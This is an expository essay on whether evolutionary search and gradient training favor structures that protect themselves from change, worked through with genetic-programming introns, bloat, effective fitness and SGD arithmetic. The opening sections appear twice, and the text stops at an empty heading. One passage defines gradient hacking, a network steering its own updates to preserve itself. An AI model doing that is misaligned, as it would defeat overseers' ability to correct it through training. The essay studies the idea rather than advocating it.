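# Whether selection over programs favors structures that shield themselves from modification

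## Evolved programs, trained networks and the ways a structure can escape change

Genetic programming (GP) searches for computer programs by keeping a population of them, copying the better ones more often than the worse ones, and altering the copies at random. Since the late 1980s, researchers have used it to fit formulas to data, design circuits and control robots. Over a long run, the programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing. One explanation is that the useless code protects the useful code, because a random alteration that hits a useless part does no harm. If that is right, selection over programs can favor structures that shield themselves from modification, even when shielding is not part of the goal.

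Like evolved programs, neural networks go through many changes, but training computes each change to reduce the network's error. Whether structures that shield themselves from modification could also arise in networks depends on how selection and training work.

### One generation of genetic programming

Most GP systems store a program as a tree, with functions such as + at the branching points, and variables and constants at the tips. A run starts with random trees, then repeatedly evaluates, selects, crosses over and mutates them. In *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) work through a run small enough to follow by hand. The goal is a program that computes x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The population has four programs, whereas a real run would have hundreds or thousands.

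Evaluation runs every program on a set of test cases, here 21 values of x, and adds up the errors. The four random trees compute x + 1 (total error 7.7), x² + 1 (11.0), the constant 2 (17.98) and x (28.7). A program's fitness is its score on this evaluation, so in this run low error means high fitness.

Selection picks the parents of the next generation at random, with fitter programs more likely to be chosen. A common version, tournament selection, draws a few programs at random and takes the best of them. Bad programs can still have offspring, and the best program is not guaranteed any. In the example, x + 1 is selected and copied unchanged into the next generation.

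Crossover replaces a piece of one program with a piece of another. On trees, it picks a random point in each parent, then replaces the branch at that point in a copy of the first parent with a copy of the second parent's branch. One crossover in the example starts from `1 + x*x` and replaces the first `x` of the product with `x + 1` from the other parent, which gives exactly the target, `1 + (x+1)*x`. The other crossover of that generation turns `x + 1` into `x` and raises the error from 7.7 to 28.7. A change like this, which leaves the offspring less fit than its parent, is called destructive.

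Mutation randomly alters one or more elements of a single program. Here it replaces the 2 in the tree `2 + 0` with a random new branch, `x/x`, which equals 1. The error drops from 17.98 to 11.0. Traditionally, crossover produces about 90% of the offspring and mutation around 1%, though many systems use quite different mixtures.

Neither operator depends on what the altered piece does. Selection alone directs the search, and it acts after a change has damaged or improved the program.

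Programs can also be lists of instructions, as in linear genetic programming. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (Huang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format. Each instruction reads values from registers (numbered memory cells) or from the inputs, applies a function, and writes the result to a register. The system runs the list from top to bottom and outputs the final value of one designated register. Evaluation and selection work as before. Crossover swaps unbroken stretches of instructions between two lists, and since the stretches usually differ in length, programs can grow or shrink. *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning* (2021) describes two kinds of mutation. A micro mutation changes one operator or operand inside an instruction, and a macro mutation inserts or deletes a whole instruction.

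### Introns and bloat

The tree `x + 0*(x*x - 3*x)` always outputs x. The part `0*(x*x - 3*x)` is an intron, which is code in an evolved program that can be removed without changing the output on the test cases. The term comes from genetics, where introns are stretches of a gene that the cell cuts out before it makes a protein.

The tree has eleven nodes, seven of them inside the brackets. No change to those seven affects the output, which stays at x. The multiplication sign and the zero also belong to the intron, since deleting the whole term is harmless, but altering them can break the program. Changing the 0 to a 2, for example, makes the output depend on the bracketed code.

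In a list of instructions, introns usually look like this:

```
R1 = x * x
R2 = x + 3
R0 = R1 + x
```

The output is R0, and no instruction reads R2, so the middle line has no effect. A mutation anywhere in the calculation `x + 3` is harmless. But if a mutation changes the last line to `R0 = R1 + R2`, the middle line starts to affect the output. *A Probabilistic Linear Genetic Programming with Stochastic Context-Free Grammar* (2017) lists this as one use of such code, because it makes a program more flexible.

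The definition covers only behavior on the test cases. If a branch runs only when x is above 15 and every test case has x below 1, the branch is an intron for the purposes of selection, even though it would change the program's behavior on other inputs.

Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, borrow another pair of terms from biology for this distinction. The genotype is the structure that crossover and mutation alter, and the phenotype is the part that determines behavior. In a list of instructions, the two are fairly easy to separate by tracing which registers feed the output. Useless code is harder to find in a tree because it typically runs and produces numbers that happen to make no difference.

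Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. Poli and colleagues describe how average size typically stays roughly level for a number of generations, then starts to climb quickly while fitness hardly changes. Some growth can be necessary, since a run that starts from tiny random programs may need bigger ones to solve the problem. But bloated programs take longer to run, are hard to read, and may do worse on new data, so practitioners mostly regard bloat as a nuisance.

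Angeline, whose 1994 book chapter was probably the first to connect this extra code with introns, viewed it more favorably, writing that introns emerge "to protect the developing program from crossover". Some engineers have since treated this protection as an advantage. *Drag reduction of a car model by linear genetic programming control* (2016) lists it among the reasons for choosing instruction lists over trees. But Angeline's phrase "to protect" is a claim about why introns exist, which goes beyond observing what they do.

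### One step of gradient descent

A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, which in a large language model number in the billions. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short distance against its slope:

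new parameters = old parameters − λ × gradient

Here λ is the learning rate, a small number that the person running the training chooses.

For example, suppose a model with two parameters predicts a·x + b, with a = 1 and b = 1, and the training example is x = 2 with correct answer 7. The prediction is 3, and the loss, here the squared error, is (3 − 7)² = 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (3 − 7) × 2 = −16 for a and 2 × (3 − 7) = −8 for b. Both are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. With λ = 0.01, a rises to 1.16 and b to 1.08, which raises the prediction to 3.4 and lowers the loss to 12.96.

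One can estimate that fall before taking the step, using a standard approximation that *Machine Learning* (2025) derives. A small step changes the loss by about −λ times the sum of the squared slopes. In the example, that is −0.01 × (256 + 64) = −3.2, while the true change is −3.04. The approximation holds only for small steps. With λ = 0.3, the same update overshoots to a prediction of 15, and the loss rises to 64.

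Real training sets are too large to go through in full for every update, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of the data. Different batches can move a parameter in different directions. Suppose the next batch is the single example x = 0 with correct answer 0. The model now predicts 1.08, which is too high, so b moves back down a little. The value of a stays the same, because the output does not depend on a when x = 0, which makes the slope for a zero.

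Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on new data or a new objective. It usually uses the same update rule as the original training. That rule does nothing to preserve the old parameter values, so they change if changing them would reduce the new loss.

The main difference between genetic programming (GP) and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is how they choose changes. GP blindly alters a few places in a program, and selection then keeps or discards the result. SGD moves every parameter whose slope is not zero, in a direction computed beforehand to lower the loss.

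## Evolved programs, trained networks and the ways a structure can escape change

Genetic programming (GP) searches for computer programs by keeping a population of them, copying the better ones more often than the worse ones, and altering the copies at random. Since the late 1980s researchers have used it to fit formulas to data, design circuits and control robots. Over a long run, the programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing. One explanation is that the useless code protects the useful code, because a random alteration that hits a useless part does no harm. If that is right, selection over programs can favor structures that shield themselves from modification, even though nobody made shielding a goal.

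Neural networks also change many times, but training computes each change to reduce the network's error. Whether training could also favor structures that shield themselves from modification depends on how selection and training work.

### One generation of genetic programming

Most GP systems store a program as a tree, with functions such as + at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. A run starts with random trees, then repeatedly evaluates, selects, crosses over and mutates them. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, work through a run small enough to follow by hand. The goal is a program that computes x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The population has four members, whereas a real run would have hundreds or thousands.

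Evaluation runs every program on a set of test cases, here 21 values of x, and adds up the errors. The four random trees compute x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2, and x, with total errors of 7.7, 11.0, 17.98 and 28.7 respectively. A program's fitness is its score on this evaluation, so in this run lower error means higher fitness.

Selection picks the parents of the next generation at random, with fitter programs more likely to be chosen. A common version, tournament selection, draws a few programs at random and takes the best. Bad programs still have some chance of having offspring, and the best program is not guaranteed any. In the example, x + 1 is selected and copied unchanged into the next generation.

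Crossover replaces a piece of one program with a piece of another. On trees, it picks a random point in each parent, then replaces the branch at that point in a copy of the first parent with a copy of the second parent's branch. One crossover in the example starts from `1 + x*x` and replaces the first `x` of the product with `x + 1` from the other parent. The result, `1 + (x+1)*x`, is the target. The other crossover of that generation turns `x + 1` into `x`, which raises the error from 7.7 to 28.7. A change like this, which leaves the offspring less fit than its parent, is called a destructive change.

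Mutation randomly alters one or more elements of a single program. Here it replaces the 2 in the tree `2 + 0` with a random new branch, `x/x`, which equals 1. The error drops from 17.98 to 11.0. Traditionally, crossover produces about 90% of the offspring and mutation around 1%, though some systems use quite different mixtures.

Both operators alter pieces of a program regardless of what those pieces do. Only selection directs the search, and it acts after a change has made the program better or worse.

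Programs can also be lists of instructions, as in linear genetic programming. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (Huang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format. Each instruction reads values from registers (numbered memory cells) or from the inputs, applies a function, and writes the result to a register. The system runs the list from top to bottom and outputs the final value of a designated register. Evaluation and selection work as before. Crossover swaps unbroken stretches of instructions between two lists. These stretches usually differ in length, so programs can grow or shrink. *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning* (2021) describes two kinds of mutation. A micro mutation changes one operator or operand inside an instruction, and a macro mutation inserts or deletes a whole instruction.

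### Introns and bloat

The program tree `x + 0*(x*x - 3*x)` always outputs x. The part `0*(x*x - 3*x)` is an intron, which is code in an evolved program whose removal doesn't change the output on the test cases. The term comes from genetics, where introns are stretches of a gene that the cell cuts out before it makes a protein.

The tree has eleven nodes, seven of them inside the brackets. Changing any of those seven leaves the output at x. Code that is safe to delete is not always safe to alter, however. The multiplication sign and the zero also belong to the intron, since deleting the whole term is harmless, but changing the 0 to a 2 makes the bracketed code affect the output, which breaks the program.

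In a list of instructions, an intron can look like this:

```
R1 = x * x
R2 = x + 3
R0 = R1 + x
```

The output is R0, and no instruction reads R2, so the middle line has no effect and a mutation in its calculation, `x + 3`, is harmless. But if a mutation changes the last line to `R0 = R1 + R2`, the middle line starts to affect the output. *A Probabilistic Linear Genetic Programming with Stochastic Context-Free Grammar* (2017) describes this as an advantage because it makes programs more flexible.

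The definition covers only behavior on the test cases. If a branch runs only when x is above 15 and every test case has x below 1, the branch is an intron for the purposes of selection, even though it would change the program's behavior on inputs above 15.

Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, borrow another pair of terms from biology. The genotype is the structure that crossover and mutation alter, and the phenotype is the part that determines behavior. In a list of instructions, the two are fairly easy to separate by tracing which registers feed the output. In a tree, the useless code is harder to find because it mostly does run, producing numbers that don't affect the result.

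Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. Poli and colleagues write that average size typically stays roughly level for a number of generations, then climbs quickly while fitness hardly changes. Not all growth is bloat, since a run that starts from tiny random programs may need bigger ones to solve the problem at all. Bloated programs take longer to run, are hard to read and may do worse on new data, so practitioners mostly regard bloat as a nuisance.

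Angeline, whose 1994 book chapter was probably the first to connect this extra code with introns, viewed it more favorably, holding that introns emerge "to protect the developing program from crossover". Some engineers have since treated this protection as an advantage. *Drag reduction of a car model by linear genetic programming control* (2016) gives it as one of the reasons for choosing instruction lists over trees. However, the word "to" in Angeline's phrase turns an observation about what introns do into a claim about why they are there.

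### One step of gradient descent

A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, which in a large language model number in the billions. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short distance against its slope:

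new parameters = old parameters − λ × gradient

Here λ is the learning rate, a small number that the person running the training chooses.

For example, suppose a model predicts a·x + b, with parameters a = 1 and b = 1, and the training example is x = 2 with correct answer 7. The prediction is 3, and the loss, which is the squared error, is (3 − 7)² = 16. The slope for a is 2 × (3 − 7) × 2 = −16, and the slope for b is 2 × (3 − 7) = −8. Both are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. With λ = 0.01, a rises to 1.16 and b to 1.08. The prediction rises to 3.4 and the loss falls to 12.96.

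One can estimate that fall before taking the step. In the standard approximation, which *Machine Learning* (2025) derives in one line, a small step changes the loss by about −λ times the sum of the squared slopes. In the example, this gives −0.01 × (256 + 64) = −3.2, while the true change is −3.04. The estimate holds only for small steps; with λ = 0.3, the same update overshoots to a prediction of 15, and the loss jumps to 64.

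Real training sets are usually too large to process in full for every update, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of the data. Different batches can move the parameters in different directions. Suppose the next batch is the single example x = 0 with correct answer 0. The model now predicts 1.08, which is too high, so the update moves b back down a little. When x = 0, the output does not depend on a, so the slope for a is exactly zero and a does not change.

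Fine-tuning continues training a network on new data or a new objective. The basic update is the same and does nothing to preserve the old parameter values, so they change if a small change would lower the new loss.

GP differs from SGD mainly in that it alters a few places in a program blindly and then selects among the results, while SGD moves every parameter with a nonzero slope in a direction computed to lower the loss. Evolved programs also compete with each other. If two programs are equally fit but one loses fewer offspring to destructive changes, its line should spread, and GP researchers use the term "effective fitness" for fitness corrected for such losses. Ordinary SGD trains a single network, which has no rivals or offspring, so if SGD favors shielded structures at all, the reason must lie in where the updates move the parameters and where the parameters settle.

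### Four ways to escape change

Shielding, in a broad sense, is any property of a structure that makes changes to it rarer or less consequential. It can come about in quite different ways:

- Changes land elsewhere. In `x + 0*(x*x - 3*x)`, an operator that picks one node at random has a 7 in 11 chance of hitting the harmless bracket. This depends on the operator making few alterations. One that altered all eleven nodes at once would hit the working part every time.
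- Changes land but do little. A program might compute the same quantity three times and return the median, so that damage to any one copy leaves the output intact. The counterpart in a network is flatness, where the loss rises little when the parameters shift slightly.
- Changes never arrive. If every training example had x = 0, the slope for a would always be zero and SGD would never move it. In GP, a designer could get the same effect by barring crossover and mutation from part of the program.
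- The structure influences which changes happen. A GP system could let each program carry its own crossover settings, which would then evolve along with the rest. A network whose outputs become part of its later training data affects the gradients it will receive. Gradient hacking is the hypothetical extreme, in which part of a network influences its own gradient updates so as to preserve itself.

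Dead code, spare copies and zero gradients can shield a structure from change without any information about the process that makes the changes, whereas gradient hacking, as people usually imagine it, would require a lot of information about that process.

### Three questions about any shielded structure

Claims about shielding tend to run together three questions that need separate answers.

Whether the structure reduces change is the easy question, at least in principle. An experimenter can alter the program or network many times, in the way the search procedure would, and compare the damage with that done to a similar program or network without the structure.

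A snapshot of a population cannot show whether a structure arose because it reduces change. In the four-program run of Poli and colleagues, the tree for x + 1 is actually `(x+1) - 0`, and the tree for x is `x*(-1 - (-2))`. Both contain removable code, and both come from the initial random population, before any selection. Such code might later multiply because it protects the code around it, or it might multiply for some other reason, with protection as a side effect. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the conditions, for instance by making alterations harmless, and seeing whether the useless code still accumulates.

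A structure that resists random changes may not resist deliberate ones. In `x + 0*(x*x - 3*x)`, the bracket is multiplied by zero, so random edits that land there don't affect the output, but a programmer who can read the code will skip the bracket and edit the part that works. A structure can also resist gradient descent but not random changes. Suppose a model predicts a·b·x, and both a and b are zero. The slope for each parameter is proportional to the other, so both slopes are zero on any batch and SGD can never move either parameter. A random change to just one of them lets SGD move the other, as long as the predictions are still wrong.

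## How dead code lowers the chance of a harmful change

When crossover hits the working part of a program, it usually makes the program worse. *Complexity Compression and Evolution* (Nordin and Banzhaf, 1995) recorded the effect of every crossover in one early generation of a run that fitted a polynomial to data. Most often the error more than doubled, and the second most common result was no change. Two equally fit parents can therefore leave very different numbers of undamaged offspring, depending on how much of each parent's code can change without harm.

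Several researchers proposed within about two years that dead code spreads for this reason. Tackett (1994), in *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs*, traces the idea to Singleton, another GP researcher, and calls it the "defense against crossover" hypothesis. Angeline suggested the same about introns in 1994. So did Altenberg (1994), in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*, though Altenberg also became one of the idea's first critics. Nordin and Banzhaf then put the idea into an equation that can be used to calculate how much a given amount of dead code should benefit a program.

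### Effective fitness

Suppose a GP system selects parents in proportion to their fitness, and crossover is the only operator that alters the copies. How a program fares then depends on these quantities:

- f is the program's fitness, with higher values better.
- p_c is the probability that a copy goes through crossover.
- p_d is the probability that a crossover landing in active code makes the program worse.
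- C_e is the length of the active code, which Nordin and Banzhaf call effective complexity.
- C_a is the total length, or absolute complexity.

Selection alone would multiply the program's share of the population by f/f̄, where f̄ is the population's average fitness. A fraction p_c of the new copies then goes through crossover. If crossover is equally likely to strike anywhere, it strikes active code with probability C_e/C_a, and there it does damage with probability p_d. Multiplying the three gives the fraction of copies that crossover spoils, so the program's share in the next generation is about

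share now × (f / f̄) × (1 − p_c × p_d × C_e/C_a)

The average f̄ is the same for every program. Everything that differs between programs fits into one number, the effective fitness:

f_e = f × (1 − p_c × p_d × C_e/C_a)

Under these assumptions, programs spread according to f_e rather than f. Nordin and Banzhaf describe the estimate as conservative, because crossover between other programs sometimes recreates the same program by chance. But the formula counts every damaged copy as lost, including those only slightly worse than the parent, so it can overstate the disadvantage of being exposed.

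For example, suppose p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 0.8, and two programs each have 20 units of active code. Program A has fitness 10 and 5 units of dead code. Program B has fitness 8 and 180 units of dead code. The last row of the table shows the values B would have with only 5 units of dead code.

| Program | Fitness | Active / total units | Copies spoiled | Effective fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
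| A | 10 | 20 / 25 | 57.6% | 4.24 |
| B | 8 | 20 / 200 | 7.2% | 7.42 |
| B with little padding | 8 | 20 / 25 | 57.6% | 3.39 |

A would outcompete B if both had the same amount of dead code, but B's 180 units let it spread at A's expense despite being worse at the task. If the two start out equally common, intact copies of B outnumber those of A by 1.75 to 1 after one generation and by about 16 to 1 after five. B would gain on A even if its fitness were 5. Nordin and Banzhaf point out that a less fit program can win this way, and they call this outcome undesirable in most applications because the user wanted the fitter program.

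Only code that is safe to alter counts as dead in this calculation. Nordin and Banzhaf use the term "absolute intron" for code that neither affects the output nor is sensitive to crossover. In `x + 0*(x*x - 3*x)`, the seven nodes in the bracket are absolute introns. Changing any of the other four can change the output, so the ratio in the formula is 4/11.

Whether a change to dead code is harmless also depends on the operator. The instruction `R0 = R0 + 0` does nothing, so crossover can remove it harmlessly, but a mutation that changes the 0 to a 2 alters the output. If crossover replaces the instruction, the effect depends on the replacement. Another useless instruction is harmless, so this kind of intron protects better when other programs in the population also contain many useless instructions.

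### Shorter working code helps too

Effective fitness depends on the ratio of active to total code, so a program can also raise its effective fitness by doing the same work with less active code. Suppose A does the same work with 10 active units instead of 20 and keeps its 5 dead ones. The ratio falls from 20/25 to 10/15, and effective fitness rises from 4.24 to 5.2.

This works only because A has some dead code. In a program without any, the ratio in the formula is 1 at every length, so shortening the program doesn't change it. Nordin and Banzhaf therefore expect evolved programs to end up with a small working part inside a growing mass of useless code.

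The pressure toward short working code can favor removing useful code. If A loses 15 of its 20 active units and its fitness drops from 10 to 7, it has 5 active units out of 10, and its effective fitness rises slightly, from 4.24 to 4.48. A program can reduce its active code less destructively by moving a repeated block into a subroutine. Three copies of an eight-unit block take 24 units, whereas one copy and three one-unit calls take 11, plus the units needed for the definition. Nordin and Banzhaf suggest that this is a main reason evolved programs use subroutines when a system offers them, although they had only preliminary results to support it.

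A program could also restrict where crossover may cut. *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming* (Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf, 1995) describes a system with a version of this. An explicitly defined intron is a value that changes the chance of a cut at a possible crossover point, so programs could evolve protection without growing dead code. Adding these introns could improve fitness, performance on new data and computing time. They also partly replaced ordinary introns, as one would expect if ordinary introns spread because they protect programs. In some situations, however, the two kinds seemed to work together.

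### What happened in an actual run

Nordin and Banzhaf tested whether real programs follow this pattern by evolving a population of 2,000 instruction lists to match a polynomial at ten test points. They measured dead code by replacing each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and checking whether the output changed. This method misses instructions that cancel each other, such as `a = a + 1` followed by `a = a - 1`, but these made up a small proportion of the code, and simpler introns soon replaced them.

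From generation 2 to 7, fitness improved quickly and program length changed little. As the improvement slowed, the active code got shorter. Total length then began to grow exponentially while the active code stayed short. After generation 15, destructive crossovers became less frequent as the share of dead code rose.

The run therefore supports the claim that dead code reduces damage. It provides much less evidence about why the dead code was there, since any process that filled programs with useless instructions would also have made crossover less destructive.

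The timing of dead code's growth favors the protection hypothesis. Early in a run, a program can outcompete others by solving the problem better. Once improvements are hard to find, success depends more on leaving undamaged offspring, and that is when dead code grew rapidly.

The exponential growth is harder to explain by protection alone. Each doubling of B's length halves the share of spoiled copies, from 7.2% at 200 units to 3.6% at 400 and 1.8% at 800. Because every doubling helps, the formula gives no length at which growth should stop. But each doubling helps less than the one before, so growth from protection alone should slow down. In longer runs, Nordin and Banzhaf saw total length keep growing exponentially without limit, which suggests that something besides protection may have contributed.

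They also subtracted a moderate length penalty from each program's fitness. The introns disappeared completely after some generations, but the run then failed to reach an optimal solution. A tight cap on program size sometimes sped up the search but often made it fail. Both results fit the idea that programs without introns lose too many good offspring. They also fit the simpler explanation that the penalty outweighed accuracy and the cap left too little room.

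### One mutation per program or one per instruction

*The Struggle for Existence* (Stevenson, 2023) came closer to testing the cause directly. In its simulation, programs control agents that search a grid for food and reproduce. Each program is a string of at most 27 instructions. Four instructions look for food in different directions, M moves the agent, and X makes it reproduce. Programs spread by leaving more descendants, with no fitness score. Each offspring receives a copy of its parent's program, with a 1 in 30 chance of a mutation that changes, adds or deletes one instruction. There is no crossover.

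Under most settings, useless code could not build up, because agents that took time to execute it lost out to agents that did not. The exception was the setting in which reproduction used no resources and always succeeded if there was room. There, all the successful agents died within their first turn. In the run that Stevenson presents, a turn lasted two instructions, so the agents never executed anything after the second and could carry extra instructions without any disadvantage.

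The two-instruction program XM took over at first. After 20,000 generations, longer and longer programs with the same executed code appeared and quickly displaced it. Stevenson then changed the mutation rule so that every instruction had its own chance of mutating, which removed the longer programs' advantage.

Under the original rule, each offspring gets at most one mutation, at a random place in its program. The chance that an offspring has a mutation in one of the two working instructions is 1 in 30 for XM, but only about 1 in 400 for a program of 27 instructions. If each instruction instead has its own 1 in 30 chance of mutating, the chance that at least one of the two working instructions mutates is about 1 in 15, whether the program has two instructions or 27. The additional instructions add mutations without reducing the number that hit the working part.

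Padding therefore protects a program only when the number of changes per program is fixed or grows more slowly than the program does. Stevenson's second run removed this protection without adding a penalty for padding, so the comparison is good evidence that the longer programs spread because padding protected them. The paper shows one representative run, repeated under the two rules, in a rather special setting, so it is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

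Standard crossover on trees meets the condition because it replaces one branch per offspring, regardless of tree size, and a branch inside an absolute intron contains only dead code.

Dead code gives only partial protection against crossover on instruction lists, because crossover replaces a whole stretch of lines, and longer programs lose longer stretches. If both ends of the stretch fall at random, the chance that it includes the middle line of the program is about one half, whether the program has 100 lines or 10,000. For a line 5% of the way from one end, the chance is about 10%. Dead code in a list therefore works best when the active code sits near one end, and the ratio C_e/C_a describes trees better than it describes the lists that Nordin and Banzhaf evolved.

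### Altenberg's objection

Stevenson's agents inherit their parent's whole program, apart from the occasional mutation. Crossover mixes programs, and Altenberg (1994), in *Emergent Phenomena in Genetic Programming*, saw this as a problem for the protection hypothesis. Dead code guards useful code against crossover, but crossover also separates the two. If useful code keeps moving into new programs without the dead code, the dead code gets little long-term benefit from having protected it. The problem is related to what population geneticists call the reduction principle, which concerns when genes that lower recombination can spread.

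The strength of the objection depends on which part of the program one follows. Tree crossover leaves most of the first parent in place. When every function takes two arguments, just over half of the nodes in a tree are tips, so a random crossover point removes a single node just over half the time. A program like B, with 180 units of dead code, would typically pass on nearly all of it.

Code in a tree is often dead because of its position. Anything crossover puts inside the brackets of `x + 0*(...)` is dead too, because it is still multiplied by zero. Crossover can therefore replace the entire contents of the brackets without removing the protection. So the objection is fairly weak for the main body of a program, which stays in place while its branches are replaced.

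When crossover copies a branch into another program, only the dead code inside that branch goes with it. Suppose crossover copies the working `x` out of `x + 0*(x*x - 3*x)`. The bracketed code, which is dead because it is multiplied by 0, stays behind, and the risk to the copied `x` then depends on the code around it in the new program.

Nordin and colleagues distinguish two roles for introns that match this difference: "global" protection of an entire program and "structural" protection, which preserves useful building blocks within the population. Altenberg's objection weakens the case for the structural role more, at least when programs are trees. When programs are lists, crossover can cut harmlessly in the useless instructions on either side of a good block, and when it moves the block, it can move some of those instructions too.

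Altenberg offered two other explanations for the growth of useless code. One is hitchhiking, in which useless code spreads because it happens to be next to useful code that crossover copies. Tackett, who also favored this explanation, noted that any useful expression can sit inside infinitely many larger expressions that do nothing more than it does, so a crossover that copies the useful part intact is likely to copy some extra code too. Hitchhiking also requires dead and useful code to stay together, so the same objection applies, but less severely, because hitchhiking code needs to be in the same branch as the useful code for only one transfer, whereas protective code must still be there at the next crossover.

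The other alternative is upward drift, in which an asymmetry in crossover makes programs grow without selection. For instance, a program cannot shrink below one node but can grow much larger. If drift is the explanation, programs should get longer even when the system picks parents at random.

### Why conservative code can win

Altenberg's own theory is about blocks of code rather than whole programs. Crossover copies a block into a new program, and if that program does well, selection copies the block along with it. The block's spread depends on its constructional fitness, which is how well programs do when crossover adds the block to them. Altenberg distinguishes this from schema fitness, the average fitness of the programs that already contain the block. A constant that completes one excellent formula and ruins every other program could have a high schema fitness and a low constructional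 fitness.

Selection for constructional fitness can increase evolvability, since blocks of code that tend to improve the programs they enter will multiply. But Altenberg also predicted that programs may shift from innovative to conservative code as a population matures, since a block that never improves a program can still multiply if it rarely does harm.

Suppose that adding an innovative block improves a program 10% of the time and damages it 90% of the time. Adding a conservative block leaves the program unchanged 95% of the time and damages it 5% of the time. An improved program leaves three copies, an unchanged one leaves one, and a damaged one leaves none. The innovative block then averages 0.3 copies per transfer, and the conservative block averages 0.95. Selection therefore favors the conservative block, even though only the innovative block can improve a program.

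As a remedy, Altenberg proposed soft brood selection. Each pair of parents produces a brood of offspring, the system tests them, and only the best enter the population. Failures no longer take up places in the next generation, so a parent loses little by having many of them. In the example, suppose the system makes ten offspring with each block and keeps the best one. The innovative block has a 65% chance of producing at least one improvement among the ten, and it now averages 1.95 copies, compared with 1 for the conservative block.

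The same change should remove most of the reward for padding. A crossover damages A 64% of the time and B 8% of the time. With ten independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is about 1% for A and practically zero for B. If a parent loses a place only when the whole brood fails, A's effective fitness rises from 4.24 to 9.9 and B's from 7.42 to 8, which puts A, the fitter program, ahead again. Brood selection can therefore be used to test the protection hypothesis. If dead code spreads because it protects parents from bad offspring, programs should grow more slowly when bad offspring do their parents almost no harm.

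Brood selection also saves computation and memory, according to Tackett and Carmi's *The unique implications of brood selection for genetic programming*, which compares the method to the way living things put fewer resources into offspring that are likely to be less fit. The test that sorts the brood does not need to be thorough. In Tackett's thesis, a test that used a twelfth as much computation as the full evaluation lowered performance by only about 1%.

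### An early test with brood selection

Tackett made this comparison in 1994, and the results were evidence against both the protection and drift explanations. The task rewarded programs for containing certain patterns and gave the highest score to one exact target expression. Tackett used three methods of choosing parents, two that favored fit programs and one that chose at random. Each method had twenty runs with ordinary crossover and twenty with brood selection, in which every mating produced ten offspring and the best two survived.

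In the first few generations, programs grew faster in the runs with brood selection, although they should have grown more slowly if protection drove growth. The only combination in which programs did not grow was random parents with ordinary crossover, where they should have grown if upward drift drove growth. Tackett concluded that growth increases with selection pressure and suggested hitchhiking as the cause.

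The result with random parents is a serious problem for drift as a complete explanation, at least on this task. The evidence against protection is weaker, because brood selection both reduces the harm from failed offspring and adds strong selection of its own by keeping the best two of ten. When Tackett added it to the runs with random parents, programs grew there too. This extra selection could have masked any reduction in growth that came from removing the need for protection.

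Tackett's measurements are also informative only for the first two or three generations, because a limit on tree depth and a target of fixed size restricted growth after that. But protection should matter most once improvements become rare. In Nordin and Banzhaf's run, the useless code grew rapidly only after the early gains in fitness had slowed, a stage that Tackett's measurements could not capture. A better test would reduce the damage from crossover without adding selection among siblings, and would continue well past the early gains. Soule and Heckendorn later designed experiments to separate the competing explanations.

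## Other explanations of program growth, and the experiments that compare them

*Dynamic limits for bloat control in genetic programming* (Silva and Costa, 2009) reviews six main explanations of bloat. Protection and hitchhiking are the oldest. The other four give dead code a different role or none. All six must be consistent with the same arithmetic about program size.

### The size equation

When crossover swaps branches between two trees, one offspring gains exactly as many nodes as the other loses. Gains and losses still cancel on average if the system keeps only one offspring per pair, provided it treats both parents alike. Poli and colleagues conclude in *GP Theory and its Applications*, a chapter of their field guide, that mean program size evolves as if selection were acting alone.

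Suppose programs become parents in proportion to their fitness. A program's expected share of the parents is then its present share times its fitness divided by mean fitness. Averaging size with these new shares and subtracting the old average gives

expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness

Cov is the covariance, the average over the population of (size − mean size) × (fitness − mean fitness). It is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. For other selection methods, such as tournaments, a more general version compares each size's chance of selection with its share of the population.

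This is a special case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* gives the full form for gene frequencies. It has a second term for the average difference between parents and their offspring. For program size, that term is zero when crossover treats both parents alike.

The equation rules out upward drift, Altenberg's suggestion that an asymmetry in crossover makes trees grow without selection. Crossover swaps branches between two trees, so the limit that stops one tree from shrinking below one node equally limits its partner's growth. When parents are chosen at random, size and fitness don't affect which trees reproduce, so the expected growth is zero. Tackett found no growth under these conditions, and Silva and Costa list several later experiments with the same result.

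The equation does not explain why larger programs should be fitter. Dead code does not improve a program's own score, but the protection it gives can produce a covariance between size and fitness among the offspring. Suppose half the programs have 25 nodes and half have 200, and all have 20 active nodes and a fitness of 10, so that size and fitness are initially unrelated. Crossover then spoils 57.6% of the short programs' offspring and 7.2% of the long programs' offspring, the same rates as for programs A and B earlier. If spoiled offspring have fitness 0 and sizes stay roughly the same, average fitness falls to 4.24 in the short group and 9.28 in the long one. The covariance is 220.5 and mean fitness is 6.76, so the next round of selection should raise mean size by about 33 nodes, from 112.5 to 145.

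Removing the covariance between size and fitness should stop the growth. Poli and colleagues describe a method that subtracts c × size from every program's fitness, where c is Cov(size, fitness) divided by the variance of size, recalculated each generation. In the example, c is 0.0288, and the adjusted fitness of both groups is 3.52. In runs of 500 generations on a standard logic problem, the method kept mean size close to its starting value, with a little drift. Because the method works whatever produced the covariance, its success does not help us choose between explanations.

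### More long programs than short ones

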